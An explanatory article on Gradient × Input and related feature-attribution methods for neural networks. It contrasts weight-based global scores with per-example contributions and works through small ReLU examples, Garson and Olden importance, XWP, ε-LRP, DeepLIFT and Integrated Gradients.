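# Gradient × Input: Turning Weight-Based Global Scores into Scores for One Example

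## What is the difference between a score for the model and a score for one example?

Gradient × Input is a method for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. It scores each part of the input by multiplying that part's value in the example by the rate at which the output changes when that value changes slightly. People use it mostly on neural networks, which have too many parameters to read, but you can understand the reasoning behind it with just a weighted sum.

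A model here is a function that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), called *features*, and returns a number f(x). For a house, the features might be floor area and year of construction, and f(x) the expected price. For an image, the features might be the brightness of each pixel, and f(x) a classifier's score for the class "dog". The function also contains *parameters*. Training adjusts them until the outputs fit the data, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. A classifier with a thousand classes has a thousand outputs, and an explanation deals with one of them at a time.

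An *attribution* is a set of numbers, one per feature, that should express how much each feature contributed to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines it as a vector (a₁, …, a_n) in which a_i is the contribution of x_i to the prediction, relative to a baseline input that represents the absence of the features. This definition does not specify what "contribution" means. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) defines an attribution method even more broadly, as any rule that takes an input and a model and returns one number per feature. This includes rules that ignore the input, and one such rule is commonly used for linear models.

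### The linear model

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_dx_d + b, or f(x) = w·x + b for short.

The number w_i is the *weight* (or coefficient) of feature i. The constant b, the bias, belongs to no feature.

One obvious score for feature i in a linear model is its weight. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, note that people commonly display these weights as the model's explanation, and that the resulting picture does not depend on the input x. The weight is a weight-based global score because it can be read from the model's parameters without seeing any example.

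The other obvious score is w_i x_i, the term that feature i adds to the sum. It changes with the input, so it is a per-example score. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, practitioners regularly inspect these products when they debug the predictions of linear models. This is appealing because the terms and b add up exactly to the output, so if the output is strange, at least one of the terms must be too.

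The two scores can rank the features in opposite orders. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) show this with a linear model that predicts an investor's total capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The investor puts $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂.

| Investment | Weight | Amount | Contribution to C |
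|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.05 | $100,000 | $105,000 |
| x₂ | 10 | $1,000 | $10,000 |

(The paper prints $1,000 for the contribution of x₂. This is a slip: ten times $1,000 is $10,000, and only that figure gives the total of $115,000 that the paper itself states.)

x₂ is more than nine times as important as x₁ by weight, but x₁ is more than ten times as important as x₂ by contribution. Both rankings are correct. The weights are the right guide for investing another dollar, which would become $10 in x₂ and only $1.05 in x₁. Moving $1,000 from x₁ to x₂ would add $10,000 and lose $1,050, a gain of $8,950 regardless of what else the investor holds. Explaining where the $115,000 came from also requires the amounts invested. More than nine tenths of it came from x₁, despite its lower return, because the investor had put a hundred times as much money there. Another investor with $1,000 in x₁ and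 $20,000 in x₂ would have the same weights but contributions of $1,050 and $200,000.

Units matter here too. A weight is an amount of output per unit of the feature, so it changes when the unit changes. If the model counted x₂ in cents, the weight of x₂ would be 0.10, and x₁ would lead on both scores. The contribution of x₂ would still be $10,000. In a model that combines floor area with year of construction, comparing raw weights makes little sense, whereas the contributions are all in the units of the output. (They do depend on where each feature has its zero, which is an assumption that needs its own defence.)

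The sign of a weight, like its size, does not reliably show what a feature contributes to the output for one example. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) gives the example of the model f(x) = x₁ − x₂ at the input (1, −1), where the output is 2. Here x₂ contributes (−1) × (−1) = +1, the same as x₁, although a reader who saw only its weight of −1 might think it lowers the output.

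That answer falls short of what the paper requires, though: an explanation that is itself an input pattern and reproduces the prediction. The contributions (1, 1) fail this test because the model returns 1 − 1 = 0 for them, while the weights (1, −1) pass because the model returns the predicted 2. The requirement is reasonable for a scientist looking for the pattern behind a forecast, but contributions shouldn't be expected to meet it, because they are shares of an output.

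### Gradients and neural networks

In a nonlinear model, the gradient is the nearest thing to a weight. The *gradient* of f at an input x is the list of rates ∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂x_d, each of which measures how fast the output changes as one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, ∂f/∂x_i equals w_i at every input, so the gradient is the list of weights. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) interpret the gradient of an image classifier as the difference that a tiny change in each pixel would make to the class score. Sundararajan and colleagues call gradients the natural analogue of a linear model's coefficients and conclude that the product of gradient and feature value is a reasonable place to start, though they go on to criticise this product.

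A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit j takes the numbers x_i from the layer below, forms a weighted sum z_j = Σ_i w_ji x_i + b_j, and applies a nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is the *rectified linear unit*, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. Without a nonlinear function between the layers, the whole network would be equivalent to a single linear model.

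A network with one ReLU unit is enough to show what changes. Take

f(x) = 3 · ReLU(2x₁ − x₂).

At the input (2, 1), the weighted sum is 3 and the output is 9. Raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the sum by 0.02 and the output by 0.06, a rate of 6. The rate for x₂ is −3, so the gradient is (6, −3). At the input (1, 3), the weighted sum is −1 and the ReLU returns zero. Small changes to either feature don't affect the output, so the gradient is (0, 0). The parameters 3, 2 and −1 are the same in both cases.

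In a network, the gradient is a set of coefficients that holds around one input, so it is no longer a weight-based global score. *Algorithm Descriptions*, in the documentation for Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods, explains the gradient through a first-order Taylor expansion, the linear model that best matches the network close to the input.

The gradient describes how the output changes only close to the input. Multiplying the gradient at (2, 1) by the input gives 12 for x₁ and −3 for x₂, which add up to the output of 9. But if x₁ drops to zero, the weighted sum becomes −1 and the output falls to 0. That is a drop of 9 rather than 12, because the unit switches off on the way and the rate of 6 no longer applies. This can't happen in a linear model, where the rate stays the same over the whole distance to zero.

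This is probably the best way to read a remark by Ancona and colleagues, who write that the gradient and the product carry out different tasks which "only converge when the model is linear". The remark is puzzling because their own investment example is linear, yet the two give opposite rankings. But in a linear model the same multiplier, w_i, is used both to predict the effect of a small change and to account for the present value. In a network, the two tasks may need different numbers.

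### What would a change do, and what did the present value contribute?

Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, illustrate the difference between the two jobs with a photograph that a network classifies as "scooter". Sensitivity analysis, which scores pixels by the size of the gradient, highlights pixels whose modification would make the image more or less like a scooter. Some of these lie in the empty street. Samek and colleagues explain that this makes sense because putting motorbike-like structures there would certainly raise the score. Their own decomposition method, which divides the output among the pixels, highlights only the scooter-like structures that are in the picture.

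For a linear classifier, decomposition can give pixel p the score x_p w_p, while sensitivity analysis gives w_p² or |w_p|, neither of which includes x_p. They argue for the product because a feature should count as relevant only if it is present and the classifier reacts to it. This seems right as an argument about contributions, but it is not an argument against sensitivity as such, and the product would be the wrong tool for some tasks. Ancona and colleagues mention adversarial perturbations, tiny alterations to an input that cause a large change in the output. An attacker looking for them needs to know which pixels change the output most easily, regardless of how large those pixels' current values are.

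More recent work in the geosciences makes the same distinction. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that describe a simple chaotic flow. Because the equations are known, they could derive reference answers from the physics without using the network, and they derived separate ones for sensitivity and attribution. They class the plain gradient as a sensitivity method and Input × Gradient as an attribution method. They conclude that the families of methods answer different questions and do not approximate one "true" explanation. A disagreement between a gradient map and a Gradient × Input map is therefore not, on its own, evidence that either is wrong.

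### "Local" and "global"

The terms "local" and "global" are common in the literature, but some papers use "local" for what others call "global", and vice versa.

Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a *local* attribution and the product of gradient and input a *global* one. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) use the same terms in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, but warn that other authors define them differently. Srinivas and Fleuret also call an attribution local if a feature matters because changing it would greatly affect the output, and global if it matters because it makes a large numerical contribution. Here the words describe how far one moves away from the input. A gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal step, while a contribution covers the whole distance to the baseline. Smilkov and colleagues had already used the words this way to describe a feature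 that has a strong effect globally but a small derivative locally.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau use the terms the other way round. For a linear model, they call the coefficient w_j the global attribution because it applies to every input, and the scaled coefficient w_j x_j the local attribution because it applies to a single input. Most of the wider field uses the terms this way. For Higgs and colleagues, a global explanation describes the model's overall behaviour and a local one describes an individual prediction. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) gives similar formal definitions, where an explanation is a simple model that approximates the complicated one. A global explanation must approximate it well over the whole region of inputs that matter for the task, and a local one only within some radius r of a chosen input.

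Under this wider usage, Gradient × Input is a local method, and *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) presents a variant of it as a "local explainability" technique. The paper reports that computing a thousand of these explanations took 50 minutes, compared with roughly 80 hours for LIME, a method that hides words at random and observes how the output changes. This speed allowed the researchers to aggregate hundreds of thousands of explanations. Such a summary over many examples is "global" in another sense, and it depends on the data as well as the weights. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026), a paper on vision models, lists both the plain gradient and Gradient × Input under "local explanations", which fits this usage because in a network both are specific to one input.

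The conflicting uses of "local" and "global" also appear in software documentation. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* page describes a method that averages the gradient between a baseline and the input. An option called `multiply_by_inputs`, on by default, multiplies that average by the difference between input and baseline. The documentation calls the result global attribution when the option is on and local attribution when it is off, citing Ancona and colleagues for the terms, though both settings explain one prediction. A user who knows only the wider usage, and who switches the option off to get a "local" explanation of one prediction, will get averaged sensitivities instead of the contributions they wanted. The TruLens library has a similar switch, but its *Attribution Methods* page avoids this confusion by describing it as a conversion from "influence space" to "attribution space".

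It is simplest to drop the word "local" and ask two separate questions about a score. The first is whether it depends on the parameters alone, as a weight-based global score does, or also on a particular input, as a per-example score does. The second is whether it describes the effect of changing a feature or the contribution of the feature's present value. In a linear model, the weight is global and describes change, while the weight times the feature's value is per-example and describes contribution, so one pair of terms seems to cover both distinctions. In a network, one pair is not enough, because the plain gradient is per-example but still describes change.

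## How does multiplying by the input turn a network's weights into scores for one example?

In a linear model, it takes one multiplication to turn a weight-based global score into a per-example score. A neural network has no single weight for a feature, so you first have to build something to multiply. Each feature has a separate weight for every hidden unit it feeds (a hidden unit sits between the inputs and the output), and each hidden unit has a further weight that passes its value on. The following network is small enough to work through by hand:

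f = h₁ + 2h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 3x₂).

Each feature reaches the output along two paths, one through each hidden unit. Multiplying the weights along a path gives the strength of that path.

| Feature | Path through h₁ | Path through h₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 × 1 = 2 | −1 × 2 = −2 | 0 |
| x₂ | −1 × 1 = −1 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 5 |

### Garson's algorithm and Olden's connection weights

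Garson's algorithm (1991) uses the sizes of the weights and ignores their signs. For each hidden unit, it finds each feature's share of the total incoming weight. It then adds up each feature's shares over all the hidden units and scales the totals to sum to 100%. *An Empirical Measure of Element Contribution in Neural Networks* (Mak and Blanning, 1998) gives a formula for the algorithm that multiplies each unit's shares by the size of its outgoing weight. In the example, x₁ has 2/3 of the weight into h₁ and 1/4 of that into h₂, and the shares at h₂ count double. This gives 39% for x₁ and 61% for x₂.

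Other sources give a different formula under the same name. *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks* (2021) divides each path's strength by the total strength of the paths through the same hidden unit, so the outgoing weight cancels. The code in *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm*, from the R package NeuralNetTools, has the same effect. This formula gives scores of 46% and 54% for the example network. With the outgoing weight gone, a hidden unit that barely affects the output counts as much as one that dominates it. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* keeps the outgoing weights, so "Garson importance" can mean different quantities in different papers.

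Both versions lose the signs. Kingston, Maier and Lambert explain in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction* why this misleads. If an input raises the output through one hidden unit and lowers it through another, the two effects should partly cancel, but Garson's algorithm adds their sizes. Mak and Blanning's application probably contains an example. They trained a network on the judgments of 36 MBA students about whether a firm should launch a new product. The firm's financial strength counted against a launch through one hidden unit and in favour of it through another. Garson's algorithm ranked financial strength second of seven inputs, while the two signed measures in the comparison ranked the cost of developing the market second.

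Olden's *connection weights* method keeps the signs of the weights. A feature's score is the sum in the last column of the table, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 5. The idea predates the name: Mak and Blanning describe a rescaled version of the same sum and credit it to Yoon and colleagues. According to NeuralNetTools' *Variable importance using connection weights*, the calculation also extends to several hidden layers, whereas Garson's algorithm was meant for one.

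Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, used simulated data, in which the true importance of each variable was known, to test methods common in ecology. The similarity between the true and estimated rankings averaged 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods, with Garson's algorithm last. This is a strong result, though *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables* (2015) warns that most such comparisons share certain shortcomings. The result also concerns rankings over a whole dataset, and a score that ranks variables correctly overall can still be wrong about a given example. Garson's algorithm is still used despite its poor result. *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols* uses it to rank two electrical signals as predictors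 of concentration.

Kingston and colleagues report a harder case for connection weights. They generated a time series in which each value depends on the values 1, 4 and 9 steps earlier, with coefficients of 0.3, −0.6 and −0.5, plus noise. A network with just those three inputs and no hidden units had connection weights close to these coefficients (0.315, −0.680 and −0.555). A second network, with 15 inputs and two hidden units, had its largest connection weights, 3.498 and 3.530, on two inputs that play no part in the process. They conclude that the second network had learned the wrong relationship. But they also report that the plotted outputs of the two networks almost coincided and that the errors were nearly equal (0.542 and 0.544). That would be very unlikely if two irrelevant inputs each changed the output by about 3.5 per unit. It seems at least as likely that the hidden units' activation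 functions reduced the effect of those inputs, which a product of weights cannot show.

### Multiplying connection weights by the input

Connection weights can be treated like the weights of a linear model and multiplied by the input. Koenen and Wright (2023) do this in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, taking the idea from Gradient × Input. The `times_input` option in their R package turns the global connection weights into per-example scores. They point out that the method leaves out all biases and activation functions.

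For the input (4, 1), multiplying the connection weights (0, 5) by the input gives scores of 0 for x₁ and 5 for x₂. The weighted sums at the two hidden units are 8 − 1 = 7 and −4 + 3 = −1, so h₁ is 7, h₂ is 0, and the output is 7. The scores add up to 5 instead of 7, and the split between the features is even less accurate. The score for x₁ is 0 even though x₁ supplies all of the positive input to h₁, the only active unit, while x₂ gets the whole positive score even though its only effect here is to lower that unit's weighted sum by 1.

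The error at (4, 1) comes entirely from h₂. Its paths add −8 to the score of x₁ and +6 to the score of x₂, but the unit is off and contributes nothing to the output. At (1, 1), where both units are on, the output is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and the same scores of 0 and 5 are correct. The problem at (4, 1) is therefore the number each input is multiplied by, not the multiplication itself.

The gradient fixes this. Ancona and colleagues write the gradient as a sum over paths, where each path contributes the product of its weights and the activation functions' slopes along it. A ReLU has a slope of 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, so the gradient of a ReLU network equals the connection weights computed without the paths through inactive units. At (4, 1), only the paths through h₁ remain, the gradient is (2, −1), and Gradient × Input is (8, −1). These scores sum to the network's output, 7, as they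 must in a ReLU network without biases (a later section gives the proof).

As the one-unit network showed, scores that sum correctly can still be poor predictions of what happens when a feature goes away. Gradient × Input gives x₁ a score of 8, but setting x₁ to zero gives h₁ = 0, h₂ = 3 and an output of 6. The removal effect is only 1. Lowering x₁ gradually, with x₂ held at 1, shows where the other 7 went:

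- From 4 to 3, only h₁ is on, and the output falls from 7 to 5.
- From 3 to 0.5, both units are on, their effects cancel, and the output stays at 5.
- From 0.5 to 0, only h₂ is on, and the output rises from 5 to 6.

The slope averages 1/4 over the whole distance, and 4 × 1/4 = 1. Ancona and colleagues show that, in general, the effect of removing a single feature is its value times the average gradient as that feature alone moves to zero.

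For x₁, the connection-weight score of 0 is much closer to the removal effect than the Gradient × Input score of 8, because both units stay on for most of x₁'s decrease to 0. For x₂, Gradient × Input is closer. Removing x₂ raises the output from 7 to 8, so the removal effect is −1, which Gradient × Input matches exactly, while the connection-weight score is +5. One small network isn't enough to establish which score predicts removal better in practice, and systematic removal tests come later.

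### A different linear map in each region

The three stretches in the list belong to three regions of the input space. In each one the network is an ordinary linear model with its own weights. For positive inputs, these are the regions:

| Region | Units on | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ below x₁/3 | h₁ | 2x₁ − x₂ | (2, −1) |
| x₂ between x₁/3 and 2x₁ | h₁ and h₂ | 5x₂ | (0, 5) |
| x₂ above 2x₁ | h₂ | −2x₁ + 6x₂ | (−2, 6) |

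(With negative inputs both units can be off, as at (−1, −1), and then the output and the gradient are zero.)

The same holds for ReLU networks of any size. Put the first-layer weights in a matrix W and the output weights in a row v. Let D(x) be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every hidden unit that is on at x and a 0 for every unit that is off. Without biases, the network is

f(x) = v D(x) W x.

The gradient is v D(x) W, which equals the connection weights, v W, when every unit is on. Each further layer adds another weight matrix and another D. Biases add a constant that differs from region to region. With n hidden units there can be up to 2ⁿ patterns of on and off, although many may never occur.

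A fixed global score is thus the right multiplier for every example only if the network is linear. For a single example, connection weights are the right multiplier if the example activates every path, or if the inactive paths happen to cancel. Replacing Olden's formula with another fixed global score wouldn't solve this, because the correct multiplier is (2, −1) in one region and (−2, 6) in another.

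Even a network that behaves linearly on all the available data can have misleading connection weights. Suppose x₂ is below x₁/3 in every example. The network then acts as the linear model 2x₁ − x₂, so its gradient is (2, −1) for every example. Its connection weights are still (0, 5), because they include the paths through a unit that never switches on. Ancona and colleagues found nearly linear behaviour in a very shallow network that classified film reviews, where all five of the per-example methods they compared agreed.

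*Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) argues that weight-product measures are unlikely to work well in deeper networks, because a unit's outgoing weights don't indicate its importance when the unit is inactive. The example shows that this problem can arise with only one hidden layer, but depth makes it worse. A path through four hidden layers carries a signal only if all four of its units are active. If each unit were active for half of the examples, independently of the others, the path would be active for one example in sixteen, but connection weights would count it in full for every example.

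### Signs and averages

Garson's scores are even less suitable for this kind of multiplication. Reversing the sign of both output weights makes the network compute −f instead of f. At (4, 1), the correct contributions change from (8, −1) to (−8, 1), but the Garson scores remain 39% and 61% because they depend only on the sizes of the weights. Any rule that combines these scores with the input therefore gives the same result for both networks and is wrong for at least one of them. Multiplying the scores by the input, for example, gives 1.56 and 0.61 for both. Each product has the same sign as the feature's value. If the features have been centred on their averages, that sign shows whether the value is above or below average, but not the direction in which it pushed the output.

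Averaged absolute gradients have the same problem, because taking absolute values removes the signs before the averaging. Ancona and colleagues left absolute gradients out of their comparison because such gradients cannot separate evidence for an output from evidence against it.

An unsigned score can still limit how large a feature's effect on one example can be. In *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) multiply matrices of absolute weights from the output downwards, an idea they take from Garson's algorithm. They use the result to measure the influence of hidden units, and they prove that it is an upper bound on the size of the gradient for activation functions whose slope never exceeds 1 in size, such as ReLU. Continuing the multiplication down to the inputs of the example network gives bounds of 2 + 2 = 4 for x₁ and 1 + 6 = 7 for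 x₂, while the actual gradients never exceed 2 and 6 in size. At (4, 1), multiplying the bounds by the sizes of the inputs gives limits of 16 and 7. Neither the Gradient × Input score nor the removal effect of a feature can exceed its limit in size. These limits are valid for this example but rather loose, since the removal effect of x₁ was 1 and its limit is 16.

Averaging per-example scores does not generally recover the weight-based global scores. For three inputs, (4, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 4), one from each region, the gradients average (0, 3.33) and the Gradient × Input scores average (2, 9.33), while the connection weights are (0, 5). In a linear model, the average gradient equals the weights, but the average Gradient × Input score for feature i is w_i times the average of x_i. If the features have been centred, as is common before training, this is zero for every feature, however large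 its weight. Averaging absolute scores avoids the zeros, but the result is the absolute weight times the average absolute value of the feature in that dataset.

In 1998, Mak and Blanning proposed a different average. They noted that the measures of Garson and of Yoon and colleagues include the rates of change into and out of the hidden units but omit the rate across them. So they multiplied each path by the slope of its hidden unit, averaged over the training set. For a ReLU, that average is the fraction of examples in which the unit is on. If p₁ and p₂ are the fractions for the two hidden units, the scores before rescaling would be 2p₁ − 2p₂ for x₁ and −p₁ + 6p₂ for x₂. They equal the connection weights (0, 5) only if both fractions are 1. This is probably a better global summary than the raw products, but it still gives every example the same multiplier.

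*PLAY* (Dietl, Kasneci and colleagues, 2020) instead starts from slopes at one example. It builds on LICON, which passes weights and activation slopes through the network layer by layer. To look beyond the neighbourhood of that example, PLAY varies one feature at a time across its range and reports the mean and variance of the resulting influences. The variance can reveal differences in influence that the mean averages out. In a test with artificial data, both methods ranked the four informative features correctly but assigned a substantial influence to a fifth that had no correlation with the output. LICON's scores for that fifth feature had a variance of about 10.7, against 0.15 or less for the other four, which is a reason to distrust the mean.

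### XWP: resetting the weights instead of the input

One can also alter a feature's weights, rather than multiply them by the input, and observe how the output for one example changes. Andersson (2000), in *Algorithmic approaches for studies of variable influence, contribution and selection*, examined a method that sets the weights between the inputs and the first hidden layer to zero, step by step. Setting all of a feature's weights to zero has the same effect as setting the feature itself to zero, because the network uses the feature only through its products with these weights.

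*From Weight Perturbation to Feature Attribution for Explaining Fully Connected Neural Networks* (Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou, 2026) introduces Explainable Weight Perturbation (XWP), which resets the weights to the values they had before training. The score for feature i is the trained network's output minus the output after the reset, with the sign reversed for output classes other than the target. A common criticism of occlusion, which covers parts of an input, is that the covered images may not resemble anything in the training data and that someone has to choose what to cover them with. To avoid these problems, XWP leaves the input unchanged and uses the untrained network as its reference.

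A first-order approximation connects XWP to Gradient × Input. Let w_ji be the trained weight from feature i to first-layer unit j, let w⁰_ji be its untrained value, and let g_j be the gradient of the output with respect to that unit's weighted sum. Resetting the weights of feature i lowers the weighted sum of unit j by (w_ji − w⁰_ji) x_i. If these changes are small, the score is approximately

XWP_i ≈ x_i Σ_j (w_ji − w⁰_ji) g_j.

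Gradient × Input gives input i the score x_i Σ_j w_ji g_j. XWP uses the same formula but replaces each trained weight w_ji with the change in that weight during training.

However, the changes are often not small. In the example network at (4, 1), suppose that both weights of x₁ were 0.1 before training. The approximation gives 4 × 1.9 = 7.6, close to the 8 from Gradient × Input. Actually resetting the weights switches h₁ off and h₂ on, which changes the output to 6.8 and gives an XWP score of 0.2. If both untrained weights had been −0.1, the score would have been 1.8. The two XWP scores lie on either side of the removal effect of 1, as expected, because small initial weights are nearly the same as zero weights. Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou remark that their heatmaps often resemble those of occlusion. The example also shows that the reference is less neutral than they suggest. No person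 chooses it, but it depends on the random initial weights, and anyone applying the method needs a copy of them.

A second variant, XWPc, keeps the trained weights of feature i and resets those of all the other features. Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou intend it to measure what a feature achieves by itself. But the printed formula subtracts the output after the reset from the original output, so a feature that could produce the whole output alone would score zero. In a linear model, the XWPc score of a feature is the sum of the XWP scores of all the others, which reverses the ranking. XWPc did well in the experiments, so perhaps the code uses the opposite sign.

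The experiments used networks with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 400 and 100 ReLU units, and 10 outputs. The two datasets were TMNIST, which contains digits in printed typefaces, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes. Average Drop is the loss of confidence when the top-ranked 20% of the image is masked, so higher is better. Deletion AUC is the area under the confidence curve as pixels are removed in order of their scores, so lower is better.

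| Method | TMNIST: Average Drop | TMNIST: Deletion AUC | Fashion-MNIST: Average Drop | Fashion-MNIST: Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.327 | 0.126 | 0.636 | 0.489 |
| Shapley values | 0.357 | 0.095 | 0.633 | 0.491 |
| RISE (random masks) | 0.330 | 0.170 | 0.622 | 0.564 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.350 | 0.157 | 0.661 | 0.461 |
| LRP | 0.285 | 0.203 | 0.645 | 0.551 |
| XWP | 0.308 | 0.138 | 0.647 | 0.473 |
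| XWPc | 0.352 | 0.162 | 0.655 | 0.524 |

Neither variant is best in any column. XWPc comes second on both Average Drop measures, and XWP comes second on one Deletion AUC measure and third on the other. Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou's claim to outperform classical occlusion holds for XWP on the clothes but not on the digits, where the classical method does better on both measures. The comparison also omits Gradient × Input, although the first-order argument makes it the natural baseline.

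They also emphasise how clean the XWP heatmaps look, which follows partly from the arithmetic. If a pixel's value is zero, its weights have no effect on the output, so resetting them changes nothing and the pixel's XWP score is exactly zero. The background in images of this kind is usually coded as zero, and it is then blank in the heatmap whatever the network has learned.

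## Which attribution methods are this same product with a different multiplier?

Several well-known attribution methods replace the gradient in Gradient × Input with a different multiplier. They multiply the input, or its difference from a reference input, by a number computed from the paths through the network. They differ in how that number accounts for the activation functions on those paths.

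### Where the product came from

An early version of the product comes from work on text. Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, wanted to find the sentences in a film review that reveal whether the reviewer liked the film. Their network represents each word by an *embedding*, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Formally, a word is a 1 at its place in the dictionary and a 0 everywhere else, and the 1 selects the embedding. To score a word, they took the derivative of the network's loss (the error that training minimises) with respect to that 1. By the chain rule, this is

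δ₁e₁ + δ₂e₂ + … + δ_k e_k,

where the e's are the components of the embedding and the δ's are the gradient for those components. This is Gradient × Input summed over the embedding, although Denil and colleagues arrived at it as an ordinary gradient and used only its absolute value. They also differentiated the loss for an inverted label, the opposite of what the network had predicted, rather than the output.

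They scored whole sentences in the same way and checked the selection with a separate classifier trained on full reviews. That classifier was right on 83.0% of reviews when given the full text, 82.8% when given only the top-scoring fifth of the sentences, and 73.2% when given a random fifth.

For images, the product began as a way to improve saliency maps, which show the size of the gradient at each pixel. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) reported in *Not Just A Black Box* that multiplying the gradient by the input improved these maps substantially. They justified the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero, but they included it mainly as a baseline for comparison with DeepLIFT, the rival method their paper introduced.

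Better-looking maps are weak evidence for the product. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, trained a network on handwritten digits and found that the product gave very crisp maps on clean images. They attribute this partly to the background pixels, which are zero and so score zero. When they added noise to the images, the product's maps got worse, while the plain gradient maps stayed fairly stable. Ancona and colleagues also find it unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the original image.

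### One chain rule with different factors

Ancona and colleagues start from the gradient as a sum over paths and replace each activation function's slope with a general factor g(z), where z is the weighted sum that enters a unit. The score of feature i becomes

(x_i − x′_i) × Σ over paths (product of the weights × product of the factors g(z)),

where x′ is the reference input. Writing φ for the activation function and z′ for the unit's weighted sum at the reference input, the methods are:

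| Method | Factor g at each unit | Reference input |
|---|---|---|
| Connection weights × input | 1 | zero |
| Gradient × Input | φ′(z), the slope | zero |
| ε-LRP | φ(z) / z, output over input | zero |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | (φ(z) − φ(z′)) / (z − z′), change in output over change in input | chosen by the user |

The top row uses Olden's connection weights. ε-LRP is the version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation that uses a small constant ε to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. DeepLIFT compares each unit's value with its value on the reference input. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents the current version of DeepLIFT, including the Rescale rule.

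The common form also makes these methods simpler to implement. Standard software already computes gradients by the chain rule, so a programmer can replace the slope it uses for each activation function, then multiply the result by the input to get ε-LRP or by the input's difference from the reference to get DeepLIFT. Ancona and colleagues implement ε-LRP this way in five lines of code.

Integrated Gradients has no separate factor for each unit. Sundararajan and colleagues average the gradient of the whole network along the straight line from the reference input to the actual input:

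IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The gradient is taken at the reference input when α = 0 and at the actual input when α = 1. In practice, programs replace the integral with an average of the gradients at points on the line, which Sundararajan and colleagues say takes 20 to 300 calls to the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes Gradient × Input as the one-step version of this average with a zero reference, which is correct if that step uses the gradient at the actual input.

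### Why ε-LRP equals Gradient × Input in a ReLU network

LRP doesn't mention gradients. It begins with the output, calls that number the *relevance* of the output unit, and passes it down layer by layer. Each unit j divides its relevance r_j among the units below it in proportion to what each supplied to its weighted sum:

r_i = Σ_j (w_ji x_i / z_j) r_j, with z_j = Σ_i w_ji x_i + b_j.

(The ε rule adds ε to z_j, or subtracts it if z_j is negative. The proof assumes that ε is small enough to ignore.)

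The earlier network is f = h₁ + 2h₂, with h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 3x₂). At (4, 1) the output is 7, all of it from h₁, so h₁ receives a relevance of 7 and h₂ receives 0. The weighted sum at h₁ is 8 − 1 = 7, so x₁ gets 8/7 of the relevance, which is 8, and x₂ gets −1/7 of it, which is −1. These scores equal the Gradient × Input scores.

To prove this in general, suppose that in some layer each unit's relevance is its value times a multiplier, r_j = x_j m_j. This is true of the output unit, with a multiplier of 1. Substituting it into the rule gives

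r_i = x_i Σ_j w_ji (x_j / z_j) m_j.

So relevance in the layer below is also value times multiplier. Since x_j = φ(z_j), the new multiplier is

m_i = Σ_j w_ji (φ(z_j) / z_j) m_j.

Repeating the step down to the inputs shows that ε-LRP is the input times a gradient with each slope replaced by φ(z)/z. For a ReLU, the replacement changes nothing because the ratio equals the slope in both cases, with z/z = 1 when the unit is on and 0/z = 0 when it is off.

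Shrikumar et al. and Kindermans et al. each proved the ReLU case in 2016. Both proofs also cover max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in a group. Ancona et al. later gave the version for any activation function. All these proofs require z_j to include the bias. Suppose a ReLU unit has one input of 1, a weight of 2 and a bias of 1. Its value is 3, and the rule gives the input 2/3 of that, which is 2, the same score as Gradient × Input. An LRP implementation that leaves the bias out of the denominator gives the input all 3.

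The two methods differ with other activation functions, sometimes harmlessly. For tanh, an S-shaped function through the origin, φ(z)/z is the average slope between 0 and z. At z = 2 that average is 0.48, while the slope at that point is 0.07, so ε-LRP still gives some credit to a unit whose output has almost levelled off.

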